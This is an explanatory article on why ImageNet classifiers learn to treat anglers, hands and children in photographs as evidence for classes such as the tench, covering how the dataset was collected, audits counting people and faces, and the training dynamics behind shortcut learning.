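# People in the Picture: How ImageNet Classifiers Come to Use Anglers, Children and Fingers as Signs of Fish and Objects

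## ImageNet's labels and what a shortcut is

The tench (*Tinca tinca*) is an olive-green freshwater fish of Europe and Asia. Anglers fish for it, and many photographs of tench show someone holding one up. The tench is one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a dataset that researchers have used since 2012 to train and compare image-recognition networks. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) reported that networks of a type they had built often identified the tench by fingers in front of a greenish background. The blog AI Weirdness retold the finding more strongly, saying that the network was looking for human fingers when it was supposed to be looking for a fish. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "looking for" means in a network, and on what the photographs and their labels contain.

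### One label per photograph

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web, sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups words into "synsets", each standing for one concept, and arranges the synsets from general to specific. The word "crane", for example, belongs to one synset for the bird and another for the machine. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

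ImageNet-1k is the subset that the organisers used for the yearly ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). They picked 1,000 synsets, none of which is an ancestor of another in WordNet, so the list cannot include both "dog" and a breed of dog. The list has not changed since 2012, and 120 of its entries are dog breeds. The training set has 1,281,167 photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class. The validation set has 50,000, or 50 per class, and the test set has 100,000. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the test labels are not public. In practice, researchers therefore measure accuracy on the validation set, where each tench photograph accounts for two percentage points of the accuracy on that class.

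Each photograph has a single label. To assign the labels, the organisers entered the synset's words into image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. The workers saw a definition and a link to Wikipedia and voted on whether each image contained the object. The organisers encouraged them to accept images regardless of clutter or how much of the object was hidden. Nobody asked the workers what else was in the picture, so the label "tench" means only that a tench appears somewhere in the photograph.

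The labels are also sometimes wrong or incomplete. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. They found objects from more than one ImageNet-1k class in 33.3% of the images, and no object from any of the classes in 3.8%. An angler holding a tench does not make an image multi-label, because there is no class for anglers, hands or people in general. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) list the only three of the 1,000 classes that name people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. They note that people still appear throughout the other classes, for example sitting on chairs or walking dogs.

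In 2011 the organisers added a second task, in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Russakovsky and colleagues write that this was meant to test whether algorithms learn the look of the object "rather than its image context". Most later work quotes plain classification accuracy, which doesn't include this check.

That figure improved very fast. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning entry's top-5 error (the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses) fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification track, but researchers still use the dataset. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k (the share of images for which the single best guess is right) remains the most commonly reported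 metric in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) calls ImageNet-1k the standard dataset for training and evaluating vision models, and trained 522 networks on it to compare ways of cropping the training images.

ImageNet is also used as pretraining data. Engineers take a network trained on ImageNet and adjust its weights for another task, usually one with far fewer labelled images. Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, describe this as standard practice and add that the new task is typically unrelated to ImageNet. The network starts the new task with whatever it learned from ImageNet's photographs, including anything it learned from the hands and faces in them.

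### From pixels to probabilities

Most classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k use the same steps to turn a photograph into 1,000 probabilities.

The input is a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224, with three colour values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Just before the end, it produces a fairly short list of numbers, with 2,048 entries in the widely used network ResNet-50. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls each entry a neural feature. A neural feature takes a high value when the image contains some pattern, such as scales, a wheel or skin. No one assigns these patterns in advance, and many features match nothing that a person could easily name.

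Next the network computes one score per class, the logit. It multiplies each neural feature by a weight that belongs to that class and adds up the results. If $r_j$ is the value of neural feature $j$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight for class $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant for the class, then the logit is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{ij}\, r_j + b_i .$$

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

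$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{z_k}} .$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the 1,000 values sum to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

An invented example shows what this means for a hand in the picture. Suppose a photograph gives "tench" a logit of 9, and a neural feature that responds to hands supplies 1 of the 9. Some other fish has a logit of 7, and the remaining 998 classes have 0. The softmax gives the tench 79% and the other fish 11%. Removing only the hand's contribution lowers the tench to 59%, but it is still the prediction. In a murkier photograph, where the other fish still has 7 but the tench has only 6.5 without the hand, the same contribution of 1 raises the tench to 7.5 and makes it the prediction.

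The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a hand that raises the logits of two fish classes by the same amount does nothing to separate them from each other, though it does separate both from a class whose logit it doesn't raise. The probabilities must sum to one over the 1,000 classes, and there is no output for "none of these". A photograph of an empty hand will therefore receive one of the 1,000 labels, and that label will almost always be wrong.

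### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Singla and Feizi define core features as the visual features that are always part of the object's definition. Spurious features tend to occur with the object but are not part of it, and they give the example of fingers for the class "band aid". In both terms "feature" means a pattern in the picture, such as scales or fingers, whereas a neural feature is a number inside the network. A neural feature often corresponds to a visual one, but someone has to check that it does.

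Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers the five images in a given class that most activated a neural feature, with heatmaps marking the relevant region. The workers said whether the marked pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each case, and the majority decided. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes, with five neural features per class. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, the workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious. They found at least one spurious feature for 357 classes, and for 15 classes all five were spurious. These counts are incomplete because they cover only the five features that contributed most to each class.

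Whether a pattern is core or spurious depends on the class. A human body is a core feature of "bridegroom" but a spurious feature of "tench". A spurious feature can still be informative. If most photographs of tench in a collection show hands and most of its other photographs do not, a hand is good evidence of a tench within that collection. Humans also use context. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings. But human judgements suffer much less than classifiers' do when the context is missing.

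Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the standard benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions. In their stock example, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so a rule that detects grass finds most of the cows but misses one on a beach.

As a toy example, they also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use position rather than shape. Either one was enough to classify the training pictures, so nothing in the training data indicated which one the network was meant to use.

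Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a shortcut opportunity, a regularity in the data that would permit an unintended rule, from the rule a network actually learns. The hands in the tench photographs are a shortcut opportunity, but it takes further argument to show that a network learned to rely on them.

Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-1k cannot supply that argument. The organisers gathered the validation photographs by the same searches and voting as the training photographs, so a pattern that accompanies the tench in one set will probably accompany it in the other. A network that relied on the hands could therefore score as well as one that relied on the fish. The two sets do differ in places. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class shows mainly canoes in training and only kayaks in validation. But accidental differences like this cannot replace a test that deliberately changes one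 thing.

The obvious test is to compare accuracy on photographs with and without people, but with only 50 validation images per class, the comparison can be imprecise. If only five of a class's 50 images had nobody in them, each image would account for 20 percentage points of the accuracy on those five.

### Presence, response and dependence

Talk about people in ImageNet tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

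| Claim | What it means for the tench | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | People are common in the class's photographs | Counting people, by eye or with a detector |
| Response | The network has a neural feature that takes a high value when people or hands are in view | Finding the images or image regions that activate the feature most |
| Dependence | The network's prediction changes if the person is gone and the fish is still there | Altering or removing the person, or comparing matched photographs with and without one |

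Presence is a fact about photographs, so one can establish it without running a network. It does not guarantee the second claim, let alone the third. If people were equally common in every class, a feature for people would not help a classifier choose between classes.

A network can respond to people for reasons that have nothing to do with fish. If it has to recognise bridegrooms and baseball players, it will probably develop features for faces and bodies, and their weights for "tench" could be close to zero. So the weights need checking as well. Singla and Feizi multiply a feature's average value, over the images that the network assigns to a class, by the feature's weight for that class. The product is the feature's average contribution to the class's logit. A large contribution from a hand feature would be much better evidence than the feature's existence alone, but it wouldn't show that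 the prediction depends on the hand. In the invented example, the hand added a full point to the logit, yet the prediction was the same without it.

To show that a classifier depends on a feature, one has to alter that feature in the image or find photographs that differ in it. Singla and Feizi added noise to the spurious regions of images, then to the core regions, and measured how far accuracy fell. For the class "drake", the male duck, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell by more than 40% when they corrupted any of the spurious features and by less than 5% when they corrupted any of the core ones. That is hard to explain unless the network relied on the duck's surroundings, but I would be a little careful with the exact sizes of the drops.

 

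The exact sizes deserve some caution, since noise also makes a photograph unlike anything in the training set.

 

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) tests something slightly different. It shows that each spurious feature it calls harmful is enough on its own to make a network predict the class, with no object of that class in the image. This is a stronger finding than response, because it concerns the final prediction, but it is not the same as need. A network that labels an empty hand "tench" may still recognise a tench that nobody is holding. The softmax also has no "none of these" option, so the network had to give the empty hand some label.

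AI Weirdness gives the popular account of the tench: most of the tench pictures showed people holding the fish, and so the network "assumes the fingers are part of the fish". In two sentences, this account moves from the first claim to something beyond the third. Counting photographs can show how often people are holding the fish, but testing the claim about the network would need an experiment that removes the fingers and keeps the fish.

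## Why people fill the photographs of fish, chairs and other things

ImageNet's organisers collected pictures of tench and rocking chairs without looking for the anglers and children who also appear in some of them. No step of the procedure would have removed these people. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes that procedure for the full database, and the organisers of the competition later reused it.

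### Searching by name

The organisers searched for each synset by its WordNet synonyms. Search engines would return only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the organisers used several queries for each synset. When WordNet's definition of a synset contained a word from one of its parent synsets, they also searched with that word added, as in "whippet dog" for "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average.

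These queries name a thing but not a setting, so the results depend on what people photographed and published under that name. Someone who has just caught a tench takes a picture to record the catch. A grandparent may photograph a rocking chair because there is a child in it, while a furniture shop photographs the same kind of chair empty. The query "rocking chair" fits both pictures.

The class "black-footed ferret" is an extreme case. The animal is endangered and nocturnal, so people rarely see it. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had experts check the class's 50 validation images. Only two showed the right species, and almost all the others showed pet ferrets inside houses.

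The choice of search engines matters a little, because people post their own photographs on Flickr, whereas Google's image search also covers shops and news sites. Deng and colleagues do not name the engines, and Russakovsky and colleagues write only of "Flickr and other search engines". An ImageNet conference poster (2009) lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. *Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) lists Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft's Live Search, Picsearch and Flickr, citing a 2010 talk by Fei-Fei Li, one of the organisers.

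Later accounts tend to name fewer sources. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists only Flickr, *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) lists Flickr and Google, and Luccioni and Rolnick list only Google Image Search. All three are incomplete, going by the organisers' own poster. Deng and colleagues don't break down the photographs by search engine, so we can't tell from their account how many came from personal albums.

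### One question for the workers

Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of web image search at about 10%, so they needed workers to check that each image showed the named thing. For each category, or synset, at least ten workers voted on every image in a sample, and the team used those votes to work out how much agreement the remaining images needed.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that under this design the search query fixes the label in advance, and the workers can only accept or reject it. They could reject a picture with no tench in it, but had no reason to reject one because it also showed an angler. The mix of settings in a class therefore largely matches what the search engines returned. The voting may have raised the share of anglers, since a fish held up to the camera is large and easy to recognise, but this is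 a guess.

The organisers wanted variety, so they told the workers to accept cluttered pictures and partly hidden objects. To measure variety, they averaged all the images in a synset and looked at the file size of the result. The more the images differ, the blurrier their average and the smaller the file. This is a reasonable test for pose and background, but it could not have revealed that every picture had an angler in it, because a hundred anglers in different jackets on different riverbanks would also average out to a blur.

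Each image then received a single label, which left anything else in the frame unrecorded. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average class, which leaves room for other things. Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers to name every object they could see in 10,000 validation images, choosing from a short list of plausible ImageNet-1k labels. In 2,156 of the images, there were objects from at least two classes, and in 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform, which has its own class.

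Even this recount leaves most people out, since ImageNet-1k has no label for an angler.

### Counting faces

Yang and colleagues made the most thorough count of faces, because they wanted to blur them for privacy (which turned out to reduce accuracy only slightly). They ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face detector, over all the images, which took less than a day and cost no more than $1,500. Workers on Mechanical Turk then corrected the detector's boxes. To get paid, each worker had to check 50 images, including three tests with deliberately wrong boxes. A worker who failed two tests had to start again.

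To see how many errors remained, Yang and colleagues picked 20 classes on which they expected the detector to do badly. Ten were mammals, whose faces it could mistake for human ones, and ten were the classes with the most detected faces, where it could miss some in a crowd. Two graduate students checked the 50 validation images of each class. The detector alone averaged 5.5 false detections and 2.15 misses per class, and the workers' corrections reduced these to 1.25 and 0.95.

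Since these are the hard cases, the error rate over the whole dataset should be much lower, but errors still matter for individual classes. The detector marked 32 false faces in the gorilla images, and seven remained after correction. If those seven were in different images, gorillas would have a face share of 14% even if no image showed a person. The boxes also include some nudity and other unsafe content, which the workers marked like faces. This is a small problem, since Yang and colleagues found such boxes in only 25 of 1,350 images even in the class "bikini".

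They counted 562,626 faces in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17%. The share of images with a face varies widely by class, from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1%, or one or two photographs, for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish. In 106 of the 1,000 classes, more than half of the images contain a face, and in 216 classes more than a quarter do.

How often people appear depends largely on the kind of thing in the picture. Yang and colleagues found faces in 58.9% of clothing images, 47.6% of musical instrument images and 35.3% of wheeled vehicle images, but in only 1.8% of insect images and 1.7% of bird images. They discuss these groups and the extremes rather than tench or rocking chair, but they released their annotations, so anyone can compute the share for a single class.

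Dulhanty and Wong's audit gives a rough lower bound on the share of tench images that contain people. They ranked classes by the sex of the people in them, including only classes with detected faces in at least 15% of their training images. The tench was included, so at least 15% of its training images contain something the detector classified as a face.

### Counting people whose faces are out of frame

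Counting faces can miss a lot of anglers, because many pictures of a catch show only the fish and a pair of hands. Luccioni and Rolnick checked more broadly for humans. They recruited 20 experts, each with at least graduate-level training in the relevant group of animals, to review all 13,450 validation images from the 269 classes of living wild animals in ImageNet-1k. For each image, the experts said whether the label was right and whether any humans were present. They also noted other species, blur, collages and fake animals such as stuffed toys. The experts worked independently, and their agreement was high (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

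The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, whereas Deng and colleagues' own checks, on mammals and vehicles, had suggested an error rate of 0.3%. They found humans in 6.7% of the images, with large differences between groups:

| Group | Classes | Images with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 16 | 24.6% |
| Marine invertebrates | 20 | 14.3% |
| Reptiles | 35 | 9.5% |
| Mammals | 93 | 6.3% |
| Amphibians | 8 | 6.0% |
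| Terrestrial invertebrates | 40 | 2.4% |
| Birds | 57 | 1.0% |

Fish photographs stand out for how often they include humans, mostly because of five classes of fish that people catch and pose with. Humans appear in 154 of the 250 images (61.6%) of tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar. All 16 fish classes together have about 197 photographs with humans, so the other 11 classes have about 43 in 550, or roughly 8%, which is close to the average for wild animals.

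The 61.6% pools five classes, so the share for the tench alone could be noticeably higher or lower. Only two experts judged the fish, and Luccioni and Rolnick settled ties in favour of "yes", so a photograph counted as containing a human if either expert saw one. This probably makes the count more complete, since an expert is more likely to miss a thumb than to report one that isn't there.

The same thing happens with some game animals. Luccioni and Rolnick describe pictures of hartebeest, a large African antelope, in which the people who shot the animal pose beside its body. They give no separate figure for that class.

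People are probably less common in pictures of wild animals (a human share of 6.7%) than in ImageNet-1k as a whole (a face share of 17%), but the two shares measure different things. A hand on a fish counts towards the human share but not the face share. The human shares come from 50 validation images per class, while the face shares also cover the training and test images, well over a thousand per class in most cases. The two methods also produce different errors.

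Any photograph with a human face contains a human, so in the same set of photographs, the share with humans can't be lower than the share with faces. Yet Luccioni and Rolnick report humans in 1.0% of the bird images, and Yang and colleagues report faces in 1.7%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of classes, since Yang and colleagues' bird group has two more, probably the domestic cock and hen. False detections of birds' faces could also explain some of it. Subtracting the face share from the human share to estimate how many pictures show only hands would give a negative number for birds, and there is no reason to trust this method for fish. A proper estimate would need someone to mark both faces and hands in the same photographs.

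### Men, women and children

Dulhanty and Wong made an earlier count using only automatic methods. They ran a face detector called FaceBoxes over the training set, kept detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, and used a second network to estimate each person's apparent age and sex. They estimated that 41.6% of the faces are female, 1.7% belong to people over 60, and 7.1% belong to children aged 0 to 14.

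That last figure is rough because the age estimates were off by 5.2 years on average, and by 8.8 years for children, on a test set of faces that people had rated for apparent age. An error that large easily moves a ten-year-old into the next age group. The sex estimates were also uneven. On a test set of parliamentarians' portraits, the network was right for only 69% of darker-skinned women, compared with 100% of men.

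The people in the fish photographs appear to be overwhelmingly men, which fits with pictures of anglers. The network classed 94.2% of the faces in "barracouta" as male, 92.8% in "gar", 92.4% in "tench" and 87.6% in "sturgeon", all among the 12 highest male shares in the ranking. The classes with the highest female shares include three dog breeds, one of which is the golden retriever at 88.3%. Some of those faces may belong to the dogs, since Rekognition made 12 false detections in 50 pictures of Irish setters.

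Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, used another detector, InsightFace, and found 101,070 people in 83,436 of the training and validation images. They describe this as 8–10% of the dataset, a range that also covers the higher count of 132,201 people from Dulhanty and Wong's annotations. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) repeats the count and gives the prevalence as 7.6%. Both figures seem to come from dividing people by images, so a photograph of five people counts five times. InsightFace detected at least one person in 6.3% of the images.

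Yang and colleagues' 17% is almost three times that. Their figure includes the test images, but these can't account for such a large gap. More likely, InsightFace missed a lot of faces. Yang and colleagues compared several commercial detectors, chose the one that did best on small faces and groups, and then had workers add the faces it missed.

The automatic methods also give different gender ratios. On the same training set, Dulhanty and Wong classed 58% of the faces as male, while Prabhu and Birhane's counts come to 73%. A gap this large suggests that such figures depend heavily on which faces the detector finds. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), a study of the categories of people in the full ImageNet, uses crowd workers instead, because if a detector tends to miss people from a certain group, the statistics will underrepresent them. Prabhu and Birhane call classifying gender from appearance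 scientifically flawed, and used the models only to audit the dataset.

For children, Prabhu and Birhane combined the automatic estimates with checking by hand and listed 30 classes in which children appear. This is a count of classes, so it doesn't tell us how many children there are. Applying Dulhanty and Wong's 7.1% to their 132,201 faces gives about 9,400 children's faces in the training set. I would expect the real number to be higher, 

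since Yang and colleagues later found several times as many faces overall.

### Why the people are there

People photograph a tench or a hartebeest because someone has caught or killed it, and that person poses with the animal. Whether a fish's photographs include people depends mostly on whether people usually encounter it by fishing. The rock beauty is also a fish, but its photographs contain only one or two faces.

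Clothes, instruments and vehicles are different, because people are often photographed using them. Often the person and the object can't be separated. Yang and colleagues found that face boxes cover an average of 29% of the object's bounding box for harmonicas and 31% for snorkels, so cropping out a harmonica player would also crop out part of the harmonica. A more careful search might have found more harmonicas lying on tables, but then the class would have lacked pictures of people playing them.

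Family snapshots are a plausible source of the pet ferrets and many of the children. The evidence for this is thinner, because the audits recorded who is in the pictures, not why someone took them. Rocking chair pictures probably include both people using the chair and family photographs of a baby in it. This mix is relevant when researchers erase the chair and test what a classifier predicts from the rest of the picture.

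The organisers could also have collected the photographs differently. Luccioni and Rolnick call the bias towards fishing pictures avoidable, and note that the organisers consulted no wildlife experts. Other ways of searching might not have helped. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) gives "orchestra" as an example of a related query for finding violins, but that query would bring in more people. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* describes a collection built from the tags that Flickr users gave their own photographs, and anglers' tags would bring in the same kind of fishing picture.

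Discarding photographs with people would have been difficult because the organisers had, on average, few images to spare. With about 10,000 candidates per synset and a search accuracy of about 10%, they could expect around 1,000 usable images per synset, and the ImageNet-1k training classes each have between 732 and 1,300. Excluding photographs with people would have removed about three-fifths of the images of the five angling fish.

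Recording which photographs contain people would have been easier, because it takes only one extra question per image. For the competition's object-detection task, which began in 2013, Russakovsky and colleagues searched Flickr for whole scenes, with queries such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo". In the validation and test images, they had workers draw a box around every instance of 200 kinds of object, including people. Doing the same for all 1,000 classes of the classification data would have taken far more work than asking that one question.

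## How training makes a person count as evidence for a fish

Someone who saw only the angler in an ImageNet photograph, with the fish covered up, could still make a decent guess at the kind of fish. How good that guess would be can be worked out by simple arithmetic, shown below, on the percentages in Luccioni and Rolnick's audit. They did not do this calculation themselves.

For the 800 validation photographs of fish, they give the following approximate counts, where the five angling fish are tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar:

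| | Person visible | Nobody visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five angling fish | 154 | 96 | 250 |
| The other 11 fish | 43 | 507 | 550 |
| All 16 | 197 | 603 | 800 |

Before looking at a photograph, the chance that it shows one of the five is 250 in 800, or 31%. If there is a person in it, the chance is 154 in 197, or 78%, and if there is nobody, it is 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. People appear in 61.6% of the photographs of the five and 7.8% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is about 7.9, and seeing a person multiplies the odds by that number:

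$$\frac{P(\text{five} \mid \text{person})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{person})} = \frac{0.616}{0.078} \times \frac{250}{550} \approx 3.6 .$$

This doesn't help to tell the five classes apart. If people were equally common in all five, a visible person would raise the chance of a tench from 6% to 16%, and the chance of a sturgeon by the same amount.

The signal is also much weaker across all 1,000 classes, because so many other photographs contain people. Faces appear in 17% of photographs. If the classes are the same size, seeing a face can multiply the probability of any one class by at most 1/0.17, or about 6, and only if every photograph in that class contains a face. The probability of a tench would therefore rise from 0.1% to at most 0.6%. Faces also appear in roughly half of the photographs of clothing and musical instruments, and these groups have many more classes than the five angling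 fish. A person with nothing else in view is therefore better evidence for a garment or an instrument than for a fish.

A person is useful for recognising a tench only in combination with other cues. Suppose (with invented numbers) that fingers appear in 60% of tench photographs and 10% of all photographs, that the same is true of a blurred green background, and that the two occur independently both within the tench class and outside it. Either one alone raises the chance of a tench from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both together raise it to about 3.5%, and adding a hint of a fish's outline could then be enough to identify the tench.

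A network can pick up such a combination from a very small part of a picture. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets add up evidence from small patches and ignore where in the image each patch was. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a standard input image, they reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. A patch that size can easily hold a finger and the green behind it.

### How the weight grows

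During training, the network makes a prediction for each photograph and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that it gave to the labelled class. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the weight $w_{ij}$ between neural feature $j$ and class $i$, the change is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - p_i)\,r_j ,$$

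where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, and $r_j$ is the value of the feature. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, give the same rule for two classes. The change is large when the network's probability is far off and the feature is strongly active. Whether the feature belongs to the fish doesn't enter into it.

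Take an untrained network that gives every class a probability of 0.001, and a tench photograph in which a hand feature has the value 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from the hand feature to "tench" rises by 0.0999. A photograph of a harmonica player's hands lowers the same weight, but only by 0.0001. There are about a thousand times as many photographs of other things as of tench, however, so these small reductions add up. If the hand feature is always either 0 or 1 and the classes are the same size, the average change per photograph at the start of training is

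$$\frac{\eta}{1000}\,(s_{\text{tench}} - s_{\text{all}}) ,$$

where $s_{\text{tench}}$ and $s_{\text{all}}$ are the shares of tench photographs and of all photographs in which the feature is active. The weight grows if hands are more common with tench than in the dataset as a whole. For the rock beauty, which almost never appears with people, it falls below zero, and a hand becomes evidence against that fish.

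If the network had no other evidence, training would adjust the weight until the network's average tench probability on photographs with hands matched the proportion of those photographs that are tench. In the example of the 16 fish, a classifier that could detect only people would give the five angling fish logits about 2.1 higher than the others when a person is visible, and about 0.9 lower when nobody is.

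A real network can also detect the fish. If it already recognises the tench's body well enough to give "tench" a probability of 95%, the same photograph raises the hand's weight by only 0.005, a twentieth of the earlier increase. Likewise, if the hand and the green background have already brought the probability to 95%, little error remains from which to learn the scales. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect and demonstrates it on a two-dimensional toy problem. When a slight shift of the training points let a network separate the classes along the horizontal axis alone, the network ignored the vertical axis.

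The lower layers, which compute the features, learn from the same error. In the equations of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the change to a feature's detector is proportional to the weight between that feature and the output. So once a hand feature has some weight for "tench", tench photographs also train the network to detect hands better, and the feature's early lead tends to grow.

### Which patterns come first

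A feature can get such a lead by being frequent. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only some also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they proved that a network can classify with high confidence from the first feature but with much lower confidence from the second. If the second appears in 10% of the examples and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on every example, its confidence from the second feature alone is at most 72%.

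They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. It correctly classified every test picture altered the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

Frequency alone does not explain why the classifier uses hands as evidence of tench, though. The fish is in nearly all the tench photographs and hands are in only some, so on this account learning the fish should suppress learning of the hands. The theorem also assumes that the features never occur outside the class, but hands do. If the classifier does learn hands first, something besides frequency must make them easier to learn.

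Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease "availability" and separate it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square in each image both helped predict its class. When the circle was made larger, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on it too much, even when the square was the better guide. They found the same kind of bias in small networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer, but hardly any in linear models. The bias grew as networks got deeper. An angler often takes up more of the photograph than the fish, which would make the angler more available, but this does not apply to a few fingertips.

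Other work suggests that networks favour coarse patterns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features that vary most across the raw data, often background or colour. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that, in tasks that depend on texture, networks learn from a few patterns that change slowly across the picture, even though the fine detail is more predictive. By this reasoning, a network should learn a green riverbank before the scales of a tench. But Hermann and colleagues also note that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape, and scales are a texture. These results don't settle how hard a tench is to learn compared with a hand.

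Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half was enough to classify the picture, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Neither larger networks nor several common training remedies helped.

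Two newer results qualify this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* finds that the highest-ranked components of networks trained on the same task do pick up the vehicles, so a network can apparently learn a feature without using it much in its predictions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar collages and found that changing the activation function, the nonlinear operation each unit applies to its input, changed which half the networks relied on more. Gradient descent therefore does not inevitably produce the bias. With enough training, however, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple half.

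The cause of the bias is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks change during training, reviews evidence that they learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics. It adds that the bias may actually be toward patterns that are unusually frequent in the data, which are often simple. Frequency and simplicity are hard to separate for people in ImageNet, because people are both frequent and visually prominent.

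More data can help, but perhaps only up to a point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. This description's length is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to correct its errors on the training photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule for the fish takes 600 more bits to state than a rule for the hand, but saves half a bit of corrections per photograph. The hand rule then gives the shorter total description below 1,200 photographs, and the fish rule does above that.

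Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits. With few examples, the networks used the colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a second version, each image also had a complicated watermark that was more predictive than the shape, and with enough data the networks switched to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. These features are much easier to separate than a fish and the person holding it, and the researchers expect real networks to blend several partial cues. Still, the watermark result is a reason to doubt that a larger collection of fishing photographs would by itself stop a classifier from using the angler as evidence.

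### Would a "person" label help?

ImageNet has no general class for people, so a classifier has to give a photograph of a person alone some other label. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a similar case with bird feeders, which also have no class of their own. Feeders are fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Networks trained on these photographs classify a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", and sometimes do so even when a bee is on it, although "bee" is one of the 1,000 classes.

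When two classes share a cue, a classifier tends to choose the class in which the cue is more frequent. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier mislabels many fountains as fireboats. By the same logic, it should usually label a picture of a lone person as some kind of clothing, and as a fish only if other parts of the picture fit.

Suppose the organisers had added a 1,001st class, "person", with photographs of people and no other labelled object, and had kept one label per image. The network would then have a correct label for a photograph of an empty hand. Each new photograph would also lower the weight from the hand feature to "tench" by $\eta\,p_{\text{tench}}\,r_j$. But a photograph of an angler with a tench would still be labelled "tench" and would raise that weight by $\eta\,(1-p_{\text{tench}})\,r_j$. The network would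 therefore need some sign of the fish to distinguish an angler with a fish from a person without one. Among the 16 fish classes, however, a visible person would still mean a 78% chance of one of the five, no matter how many photographs of people the organisers added.

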